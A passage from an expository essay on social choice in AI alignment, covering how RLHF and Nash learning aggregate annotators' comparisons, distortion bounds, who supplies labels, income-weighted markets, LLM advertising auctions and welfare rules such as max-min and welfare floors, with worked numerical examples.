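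The Borda count of an answer also depends on which other answers the developer included. In the example with equal label volumes, suppose the developer adds a third answer, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes 0.5 units less than B. A beats the paraphrase 55.6% of the time and B beats it 62.2% of the time. Averaged over both opponents, A now wins 54.3% of its comparisons and B wins 54.6%, so B gets the highest reward even though nobody's preferences have changed and a majority still prefers A to B.

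Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this problem is likely to arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight in the fit when many other answers are similar to it. To use the correction, the developer has to decide which answers count as similar.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that Borda-like training will sometimes frustrate large majorities, as in the paraphrase example, and sometimes erase rare but important preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. It also warns that annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. In the paraphrase example, the majority could put A back on top by pretending to prefer the paraphrase to B, which would lower B's average.

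A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so it can't set each score independently. According to Halpern and colleagues, Luise Ge and co-authors found that when rewards are linear in an answer's features, the best fit can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, a ranking that no positive Pareto weights could produce.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

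Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in average utility by distortion, which is the highest average utility a model could have achieved divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost.

In this model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Someone whose utility is 1 for one answer and 0 for another picks the first with probability σ(β). Rescaling the example's largest utility gap from 6 units to 1 gives a β of 6. If each group gets a utility of 0 from the answer it likes less, the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A instead of B halves average utility.

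The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

D is the ratio of the logistic curve's slope for very weak preferences to its average slope up to the strongest possible preference. It is therefore the largest factor by which a weak preference can outweigh a strong one per unit of utility. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D.

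Suppose β is 6 and 2.9% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The other 97.1% get 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The data therefore can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is about three times as high.

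Bradley–Terry training can do worse than this. If the developer doesn't limit how far the model may move from the original, the distortion is at most D² and, for large β, at least about β. The table gives the two upper bounds for several values of β.

| β | Chance that the strongest possible preference decides the choice | D, the best possible guarantee | D², the upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
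|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

In practice, developers limit how far the model moves, so the D² bound no longer holds. The worst-case distortion of RLHF grows at least exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if selecting one answer for a comparison can depend on which other answer is selected. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

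The exponential loss arises when the answers that annotators compare differ from those the model can give. For example, suppose β is 6 and there are three answers, P, Q and R. For 99% of users, R is worth 1, P is worth 1/6 and Q is worth 0. For the other 1%, Q is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Nearly all comparisons involve R, but the original model almost never gives R, and training can't make it much more likely to. P beats R in 1.16% of comparisons and Q beats R in 1.24%, so Q gets a higher reward than P. The trained model then mostly answers with Q, which has an average utility of 0.01, even though P has an average utility of 0.165 and would beat Q in 72% of direct comparisons.

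Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, and their bounds are for the worst case. The method may usually do much better than these bounds guarantee.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that avoids giving each answer a single score. It treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each is rewarded according to how often people prefer its answer to the other's. The developer trains towards a Nash equilibrium, where no permitted opponent wins more than half the time. The method is unrelated to Nash welfare.

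In the example with P, Q and R, the equilibrium model would mostly answer with P, because P beats Q directly and R is almost unavailable. If majority preferences form a cycle, with the first answer preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the model varies its answer.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of at most D, with or without a limit on how far the model may move. The equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons against the model with the highest average utility. A comparison can exaggerate weak preferences relative to strong ones by at most a factor of D, so the equilibrium model's average utility is at least 1/D of the highest.

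This is the best possible guarantee, but the method still can't measure how strongly people feel. With only A and B available, A wins 52.9% of comparisons, so the equilibrium model always answers with A and loses half the achievable welfare, as Bradley–Terry training does.

The guarantee also concerns average utility across the whole population, so a model can meet it while serving some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method for services that have some information about each user, for instance from settings or past conversations. The method trains one model that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, the model's distortion is at most D within every group, compared with the best single policy for that group. If the members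 of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This is a favourable case because the choice of a coffee affects only the person who drinks it. In the example with A and B, giving each group its preferred answer would produce 360 units of utility per 100 users, while giving everyone B would produce 240. But giving groups different answers doesn't settle disagreements about whether a model should help anyone with a certain request.

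The error in the guarantee also depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so reaching the same error for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population.

Another approach is to collect more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist in the population and how common each is. A developer could then maximise any welfare function she chose. How long people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

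### Who supplies the labels

As in the heart survey, people who take no part have no weight. Developers disclose little about the people who supply their labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers have published, describes the workers whose comparisons Anthropic used in 2022. They all lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a university degree. On the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, Anthropic looked for the most prolific workers. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, *Decoding Alignment* quotes only a general statement that several data-work platforms hire and manage the workers.

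*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, who sometimes work for the developer. In one larger project, more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages, but half of it was in English and 20% in German.

Paid recruitment can improve the mix of nationalities in a dataset and still leave people with unequal influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. If a developer pooled the data without adjustment, the most active annotator would have nearly ten times the influence of the median one.

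A developer who knows who supplied each label can correct for this by giving heavy contributors less weight per label. In the earlier example, she could double the weight of the minority's labels and multiply the majority's by 0.75. This full correction would lower A's win rate from 70.5% to 52.9%. A would still get the higher reward, because reweighting labels doesn't reveal how strongly people feel.

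It is harder to tell whose views a finished reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions that reward models favour with those of American demographic groups. It finds that different models show different social stereotypes and warns that a model's existing biases can affect what it learns from preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so a close match with one group's opinions is weak evidence that this group supplied the labels.

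Some developers also replace part of the human labelling with judgements from another language model. According to the 2026 review, this moves decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and the people who write its instructions. Annotators may then have little influence of any kind, and the important choices are made in the instructions.

### What a comparison measures

The distortion results treat each comparison as a report of how much the annotator herself would benefit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is usually a mistake. Developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. An annotator who marks one answer as more truthful is judging its quality by a standard, and she may have no personal stake in it. The paper calls this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement.

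They distinguish it from two other things that people call preferences. A welfare preference concerns what is good for the person herself, and Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to these preferences. An all-things-considered preference also includes her moral and social views. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but also think it would wrong the authors. Adding up their answers about enjoyment might fairly measure users' immediate enjoyment, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release the model.

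Annotators' instructions support this reading. The paper on Community Alignment notes that developers often collect "preference" data by asking people to apply an external set of criteria. Its own annotators instead gave their individual opinions, which are closer to reports of welfare, although a person can have an opinion about an answer she would never need.

Pooling labels based on different criteria can produce an objective that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. With the pooled data, the figure was 25.1%. No annotator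 or developer had decided that helpfulness should outweigh safety in a quarter of these cases; that rate resulted from fitting one model to both sets of labels.

If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the usual argument for equal weights doesn't apply to most of this data. Equal weights make sense for welfare because each person's life matters equally. When people judge quality, their answers are evidence, and some people are better judges than others. Suppose one annotator correctly judges whether an answer contains a demeaning stereotype 90% of the time, two others do so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first says that an answer is demeaning and the other two disagree, her judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 that she is right, and theirs give odds of 2.25 to 1 that she is wrong. The combined odds are 4 to 1 that she is right, but a pooled fit would favour the majority's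 answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about harm. If most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on equally weighted labels will repeat them. They suggest giving priority to annotators from the groups that an answer could hurt, partly because these annotators tend to know more about the harm. When people seriously disagree, the developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, which could mean giving a copyright holder a veto. They want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards, and comparisons to serve only as evidence of whether the system meets them.

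This is a convincing account of what most annotators do, but it doesn't remove the need for weights. A label about harm often combines a judgement of fact with a view about how much offence or risk is acceptable, and expertise settles only the factual part. Someone also has to decide which annotators are reliable. Developers commonly measure reliability by agreement with other annotators, and by that standard the annotator who recognised the stereotype would look like the least reliable of the three.

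## AI services that follow what people pay for

Pooled comparisons lose most of the information about how strongly people feel, but payments preserve some of it because a person who pays for one thing gives up others. Companies that sell AI also have an obvious reason to follow payments, and this incentive may determine whose preferences advanced AI serves.

### Barnett's prediction

Barnett (2020) predicts that if developers solve the technical problems of AI safety, AI will serve the "primarily selfish individual revealed preferences" of the people alive at the time. He thinks this is more likely than AI that serves shared human values, its developers, a government or humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He made the prediction in a February 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

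He uses "revealed preferences" to mean what people do with their money, regardless of what they believe is right. Someone might conclude after long reflection that eating meat is wrong, but if she keeps buying it without reflecting, AI will help produce it.

Barnett is making a forecast, and he doubts that the outcome would be good by the standards of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare. One commenter agreed that aligned AI would be much like giving existing people enormous wealth, but doubted that they would spend it as selfishly as the average person spends now. He suggested that billionaires may give away something like 10%. Barnett answered that the selfish 90% of spending can do harm that the other 10% doesn't make up for, as when a society builds factory farms and spends a little on making them less cruel. Another commenter pointed out that people also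 influence companies through laws and boycotts. For example, many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, although few consumers choose them.

The forecast extrapolates from how people spend now, and nobody has observed how they would spend if they were far wealthier. But there is a serious case for wanting AI to follow spending, whatever Barnett thinks of the result. This approach takes people's choices as they are and doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, as Harsanyi's planner had to. It also gives many people a stake, because a tenth of the spending in a market usually buys about a tenth of the goods, whereas a minority can lose everything in a majority vote. Barnett similarly argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a person need not be "director of the world" to influence it, because she already does so through how she uses her income.

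### Income as a weight

In the earlier example, 60 users each prefer answer A by 2 units of utility and 40 each prefer B by 6. Pooled comparisons favoured A, although B would produce twice as much utility. Suppose the users could instead offer money for the answer they want, and one unit is worth a thousandth of a person's income. If everyone earns $50,000, the majority offers $100 each ($6,000 in total) and the minority offers $300 each ($12,000 in total). B wins, as it should if everyone has an equal Pareto weight.

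If each member of the majority instead earns $80,000 and each member of the minority $20,000, the majority offers $9,600 and the minority $4,800. A now wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Each person's offer is proportional to both her income and how strongly she feels, so she effectively has a Pareto weight proportional to what she earns. These are again the Negishi weights, which also apply whenever an analyst adds up small gains in dollars. In this example, A wins whenever each member of the majority earns more than twice as much as each member of the minority.

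The problem is less severe when each person can buy her own version of a service, since giving one user a better tutor needn't make another user's tutor worse. Income matters most where people share something, such as a model's default behaviour, a limited supply of computing power, or the developer's decision about what to build next.

A flat subscription price can give poorer people even less weight than their dollars would. Suppose 100 people would each pay up to $60 a month for an assistant, another 300 would pay up to $10, and an extra user costs almost nothing to serve. A company that must set a single price earns $6,000 a month by charging $60 and $4,000 by charging $10, so it will charge $60. The other 300 get nothing, even though together they would have paid $3,000. A cheaper tier would bring them in, but the company would still have more reason to improve the product for its $60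 customers.

Animals, people not yet born and anyone else without money have no weight unless someone pays on their behalf. But Barnett expects that AIs may one day acquire legal rights, take jobs and own property. They would then have weight in proportion to what they earned, whether or not they had any welfare to protect.

### Ten periods of the same choice

The weights fitted in climate models rule out transfers, so they tend to preserve the existing distribution. Similar weights can also make the distribution more unequal when a system makes many decisions about who gets the next improvement.

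In a simple example, two people have incomes of 80 and 20 dollars, and in each period an AI company can improve one of two tools. Improving the first would raise the richer person's income by 3%, or 2.4 dollars, and improving the second would raise the poorer person's by 10%, or 2 dollars. The gains are permanent.

A company that compares the tools by dollar value picks the first one. In the next period the richer person's income is 82.4 dollars, so another 3% is worth 2.47 dollars, while the poorer person's 10% is still worth 2 dollars. The company picks the first tool again, and the gap between the two gains grows each time it does.

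A planner with equal Pareto weights and logarithmic utility compares percentage gains in income instead. Raising an income by 3% adds 0.030 to its logarithm, and raising one by 10% adds 0.095, whatever the starting income, so the planner always picks the second tool.

| | Richer person | Poorer person | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 4.0 |
| After ten periods of counting dollars | 107.5 | 20 | 127.5 | 5.4 |
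| After ten periods with equal Pareto weights | 80 | 51.9 | 131.9 | 1.5 |

If an analyst refitted the Negishi weights at the end of the first path, the richer person's weight would rise from 4 to 5.4 times the poorer person's. The divergence would occur even without refitting, because with the weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, the first tool is worth 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.024 in every period and the second only 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019.

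The company that counts dollars would have ended up with more of them if it had chosen the second tool from the start. By the third period, a 10% gain would have been worth 2.42 dollars, more than the 2.4 dollars from the first tool. A company that looked ten periods ahead would see this and help the poorer person for purely financial reasons, so some of the damage here comes from short-sightedness. But if the second tool raised the poorer person's income by only 5%, even a far-sighted company would choose the first tool every time, and the ratio would still reach 5.4. The planner with equal weights would still choose the second, and the ratio would fall to about 2.5.

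Counting dollars can also narrow an income gap. If the richer person would gain 3% and the poorer person 10%, the richer person's gain is larger in dollars only if she earns more than 3.33 times as much. Had the ratio started at 3, the company would have picked the second tool each time. These numbers are invented, and it would take data to find out whether real AI services offer larger percentage gains to people with high or low incomes.

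### Bids that change a model's answers

A company can also make money by offering a free assistant and selling advertisers influence over its answers. Researchers have begun to design auctions for this. Advertisers in these auctions bid to change how likely the model is to give particular answers, whereas in a search engine they bid for a fixed slot on the page.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) divides an answer into segments, which may be words, sentences or paragraphs, and holds an auction for each. The bids affect the chance that the model writes the segment with a given advert in view. The model can also write a segment without an advert, so an answer may contain no advertising. Suppose a model asked about hotels mentions a certain chain 5% of the time with no advert in view, and 60% of the time with the chain's advert in view. If the chain's bid gives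 its advert a 30% chance of being used, the model mentions the chain 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5% of the time.

Other designs change the model itself. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains it to use the bids, the question, the user's profile and the available adverts to produce answers that balance advertisers' value against users' experience. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) looks for "brand-specific neurons", parts of the network whose activity affects how readily the model recommends a brand. The platform then sells advertisers a level of activation from a menu. In experiments, stronger activation consistently made the brand more prominent in the answers.

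These designs show that companies could sell influence in this way, but they are not evidence that any company does. They also make one welfare weight unusually visible. If a platform maximises advertisers' dollars plus λ times a score for users' experience, λ is the weight the platform chooses to put on users. If one answer is worth 50 cents more to an advertiser than another but scores one point lower for the user, the platform picks it when λ is 0.4 but not when λ is 0.6.

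When advertisers pay for an AI service, their spending reflects what they want from users, so the argument that spending respects people's choices does not apply. A high income doesn't necessarily help users either. Advertisers will probably bid most to reach people with money to spend, so richer users may get the most heavily steered answers.

### When behaviour is poor evidence of what people value

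It is doubtful how much a person's behaviour shows about her welfare, even when no one else's welfare has to be weighed against hers. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, calls the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that she prefers them, although she would rather eat something healthier and gives in out of habit. Doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire, so a system that learned from all their decisions equally would learn some of the effects of fatigue. People may also choose strategically, or choose differently when the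 context changes.

Social media companies face the same problem when they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent looking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested such a ranking on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

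The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological set.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, as an out-group of the author | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about her own political opponents | −0.17 |
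| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological order, which suggests that they prefer the algorithm. But participants in the audit said they preferred it only slightly overall, and they preferred the chronological order for political tweets. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ, but the difference is mostly about politics. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered a single point in time.

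Stated preferences have faults of their own. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's timeline from the ten tweets that user said they most wanted. The rebuilt timelines contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the algorithm's. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

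Behaviour can also be a better guide than instructions to what someone will choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. On average, an agent that saw their past choices predicted their other choices more accurately than one that saw their instructions. However, the test measured how well the agent predicted choices, a task that past choices are naturally suited to. Even a perfect prediction that someone will eat the Doritos wouldn't show that eating them is good for that person.

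People usually think more before paying for a service than before clicking on a tweet, so these results are a stronger objection to free services that maximise engagement than to paid ones. But a subscription that renews automatically each month may reveal little about what the customer wants, since they may simply have forgotten to cancel it.

### People who have learned to want less

A more troubling possibility is that people choose carefully and consistently but have learned from their circumstances to want too little. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people who live with long deprivation often adapt their desires to what seems possible. Someone who has never had access to a good school may stop wishing for one. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and an AI service that follows spending would act on them without correcting for the deprivation that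 shaped them.

Income weights can't correct for this. Suppose a tutoring service would raise the utility of both people in the earlier example by 0.05. With logarithmic utility, the richer person would pay about 4 dollars for it and the poorer one about 1. Dividing each sum by income gives 0.05, so an analyst with equal Pareto weights would treat the benefits as equal. But if the poorer person has given up on education and would pay only 50 cents, the same calculation gives 0.025, half her actual benefit. The analyst can't tell from her spending whether she has given up on education or just has less use for a tutor.

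Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or live in good health, instead of by how far they get what they want. Nussbaum drew up a list of these capabilities, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Either way, somebody has to decide which capabilities count, and that is the kind of judgement the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Judging people this way also risks insulting those who have good reasons for wanting little. A cautious company could avoid overriding anyone by offering someone an AI tutor free for a month and seeing whether she wants to keep it. That would at least separate people who don't want a service from people who never expected to have one, although she would still have to pay after the month.

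## Language models trained under a stated welfare rule

A developer can estimate each user group's preferences separately, then combine the estimates by a rule stated in advance to decide whose preferences a model follows. A group's income, its spending and the number of labels it supplies then have no direct effect on its weight.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the separation matters. Half of a population gets rewards of 1, ½ and 0 from answers A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data can't distinguish the three and may rank A or C first by chance. A developer who learns the two rewards separately can see that B gives everyone ½, while A and C each leave half the population with nothing. All three answers have the same average reward,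 so to choose B she also needs a rule that depends on how rewards are distributed.

### The sum, the product and the minimum

Utilitarian welfare adds up the groups' utilities, Nash welfare multiplies them, and max-min welfare looks only at the lowest. All three belong to the isoelastic family, which Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, write as

W = w₁h(u₁) + … + wₙh(uₙ), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or log u if ρ = 0.

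Utilities must be positive and ρ can be at most 1. These functions rank outcomes the same way as Pardeshi and colleagues' power means. With equal weights, a ρ of 1 ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, a ρ of 0 ranks them by the product, and very negative values approach max-min. Pardeshi and colleagues inferred the parameter from an official's decisions, but here the developer chooses it.

A small gain in group i's utility raises W by wᵢuᵢ^(ρ−1) per unit. If two groups have equal Pareto weights and utilities of 2 and 10, a small gain for the worse-off group counts the same as an equal gain for the better-off group when ρ is 1, 5 times as much when ρ is 0, and 25 times as much when ρ is −1.

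Suppose one assistant serves experts and beginners, and the developer can choose between three policies.

| Policy | Experts | Beginners | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| Z | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 5.2 |

X is the best policy under the sum, Y under the product and Z under the minimum. But Y is best for every ρ between about −16 and 0.66, so a developer who is unsure how much to value equality may not need to choose an exact ρ. Z is best only under a rule very close to pure max-min.

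### Scale and starting point

The choice of rule doesn't remove the scale problem. The next table shows which policy each rule favours after two changes in how the developer measures utility.

| Measurement | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | X | Y | Z |
| Beginners' utilities doubled | Y | Y | Y |
| Gains from a status quo of 5 and 1 | X | X | X and Y tie |

Doubling the beginners' scale changes the policies' utilities to (10, 4), (6, 10) and (5.2, 10.4). The sum and the minimum both switch to Y, although nobody's preferences have changed. The product still favours Y, because doubling one group's utilities doubles all three products. A Bradley–Terry fit learns larger rewards for people who choose more consistently, so a consistent group would count for more under the sum, as a stakeholder did in the heart study when the researchers changed how they scaled the answers.

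The product has a different weakness in that it needs a zero point. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to all of one group's rewards would change the products without changing any prediction.

The status quo is an obvious zero point. Suppose the current assistant gives experts 5 and beginners 1. The gains are then (5, 1) from X, (1, 4) from Y and (0.2, 4.2) from Z, with products of 5, 4 and 0.84, so X now has the highest product. Moving from Y to X cuts the beginners' gain to a quarter but multiplies the experts' gain by five, because Y gives experts only 1 more than they already have. If the experts had started from 4, Y would still have had the highest product, with 8 to X's 6.

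The experts therefore get a better outcome because they started with more. A status-quo baseline brings existing advantage back into the objective, much as Negishi weights do in climate models. Everyone gains compared with the present, so everyone has a reason to agree. This is a good reason to use the baseline in a negotiation, but not when people dispute the starting point itself. A developer who measures gains from the model she had before training would also bring existing advantage into the objective if that model already served some users better than others.

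### Learning the groups' rewards

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, was an early method of this kind. Zhong and colleagues describe it as learning a mixture of reward models and training a language model on the max-min objective. It infers the annotators' groups from their choices, so they don't have to say which group they belong to.

Zhong and colleagues released the first version of their paper in March 2024. In their setting, the developer knows which party supplied each comparison. Each party has its own reward, but all the rewards depend on a small set of shared features that the method also learns. Comparisons from one party therefore help estimate the others' rewards without merging the parties' preferences.

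The developer then calculates a margin of error for each party and picks the policy with the highest welfare, assuming the rewards are as low as the data allow. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how far this policy can fall short of the best one under the utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough. For preferences that form cycles, they use the same kind of equilibrium as Nash learning.

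Allowing for estimation error can change which group gets priority. Suppose a policy's estimated utility is 5 ± 0.5 for experts and 6 ± 3 for beginners. The low ends of these ranges are 4.5 and 3, so a max-min rule that uses them treats beginners as the worst-off group, even though their estimated utility is higher. Beginners may deserve more attention until the developer has better data, but collecting more labels from them would be a better remedy than changing the policy.

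Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties and their weights as given, but the result can depend on how that list groups people. Suppose the beginners are half adults and half children. Under Z the adults get 8.4 and the children get 2, which still averages 5.2, while under Y both get 5. Max-min favours Y once the developer counts adults and children separately. The sum doesn't change as long as she weights each group by its size. Methods that infer groups from choices don't require anyone to define the groups by hand, but the developer must still decide how finely to divide people.

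### Answers in proportion to support

A developer can avoid naming groups by training a model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) does this using only pairwise comparisons.

People whose favourite answer is A choose it over every other answer, so their share of the population can't exceed A's lowest head-to-head win rate. The method calculates this upper limit for every answer, then gives each answer with probability proportional to its limit.

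For example, suppose 50% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, B, A, and 20% rank them B, A, C. The lowest win rates are 50% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. These add up to 130%, so the model gives A and B 38% of the time each and C 23% of the time. An answer's proportional share is the percentage of people who rank it first, so A and C get 77% of their shares and B gets nearly twice its share. Comparisons alone can't remove this error, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method based on comparisons alone can always guarantee each answer more than 2/M of its proportional share.

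The method helps when a narrow majority would otherwise decide everything. In the earlier example, 60 users each preferred answer A by 2 units and 40 each preferred B by 6. If all users reliably pick the answer they prefer, the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Average total utility is then 168 units, compared with 120 from always giving A and 240 from always giving B. Proportionality limits the majority's power, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel or for any answer below their first choice.

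Kim and colleagues compared the method with standard training on one film-recommendation task and three language-model tasks. The table shows the win rate against random films or the original language model, as well as the lowest share. A lowest share of 0.5 means the most neglected answer appears half as often as its number of supporters would justify.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Lowest share, proportional | Win rate, standard | Lowest share, standard |
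|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Favourite colours | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Level of expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Writing style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The film data came from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The colour preferences were synthetic, and GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for the last two tasks, so the language-model results provide little evidence about real users. Proportionality lowered the win rate a lot for films and colours and a little elsewhere. It raised the lowest share most for films and hardly at all for level of expertise. A setting in the method lets the developer move gradually towards the answer that beats all others, if one exists. Always choosing that answer is incompatible with full proportionality, because it leaves the supporters of every other answer with nothing.

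### What two questions per person reveal

To apply a rule that penalises inequality, a developer needs to know how widely people's utilities vary. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* how many questions each person has to answer. They represent each person's preferences as a vector of length 1 that describes how much the person likes or dislikes each feature of a response.

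A developer can find the answer with the highest average utility by asking each of many people to make a single comparison. The developer picks at random which features differ between the two options. If one person made many such comparisons, the average of the differences she accepted would point in the same direction as her preference vector, and its length would be the same for everyone. Averaging the accepted differences across people therefore recovers the population's average vector.

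This result doesn't contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal average utility, because Ge and colleagues make different assumptions. They give every vector the same length, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anyone else, and they let the developer ask about any combination of features. As in relative utilitarianism, the equal weights come from the choice of scale.

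One comparison per person reveals nothing about how preferences vary between people. Suppose half of one population likes formal answers and the other half dislikes them just as much, while a second population is divided in the same way over long answers. Every comparison would split both populations evenly, but a very formal answer would please half of the first population, annoy the other half, and leave the second population indifferent. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases because they show which preferences go together. A single question about whether someone strongly prefers one option can also distinguish them, for almost any definition of "strongly".

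With this information, the developer can maximise what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare, which is average utility minus α times the standard deviation. If there are as many experts as beginners, X has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, Y has 5.5 and 0.5, and Z has 5.2 and 0. X scores highest when α is below 0.14, Y when α is between 0.14 and 0.6, and Z when α is above 0.6.

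Unlike the isoelastic family, this rule can violate Harsanyi's Pareto condition. If α is 1.5, X scores 0, while a policy that gives both groups 2 scores 2. The rule therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though it gives the experts 8 units less and the beginners no more. With two groups of equal size, this can happen whenever α is above 1.

### Protecting small groups with welfare floors

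Max-min never makes one group worse off for no one's benefit if the developer breaks ties sensibly, but it can cause a very large loss for a very small gain. Suppose one policy gives 99% of users a utility of 10 and the remaining 1% a utility of 2, while another gives the same two groups 3 and 2.1. Max-min selects the second policy, which lowers the larger group's utility by 7 to raise the smaller group's by 0.1. That gain could easily be an error in a reward model fitted to a few people's choices. Nash welfare weighted by group size would favour the first policy by a wide margin.

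As a compromise, the developer can set a welfare floor and maximise total welfare as long as nobody falls below it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (first released August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that this is a linear problem if people's utilities are linear in an answer's features.

Welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, which makes them hard to work with directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead describe a model by its impact, meaning how much of each feature it delivers on average compared with choosing answers at random. Each person's welfare is the sum, over all features, of the amount delivered times the value she places on each unit. Total welfare is therefore linear in the impact. The possible impacts form a convex region with flat sides, so standard methods can find the best point. Some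 model can produce any point inside the region.

Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and the model chooses between two answers to each. One answer to the first question has 2 more units of detail than the other, and one answer to the second has 2 more units of humour. Always choosing these answers provides, on average, half a unit more of each feature per question than choosing at random. Ann and Bob both gain 1 from a unit of humour. Ann gains 3 from a unit of detail, while Bob loses 2.

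| Objective | Detailed answer chosen | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Always | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
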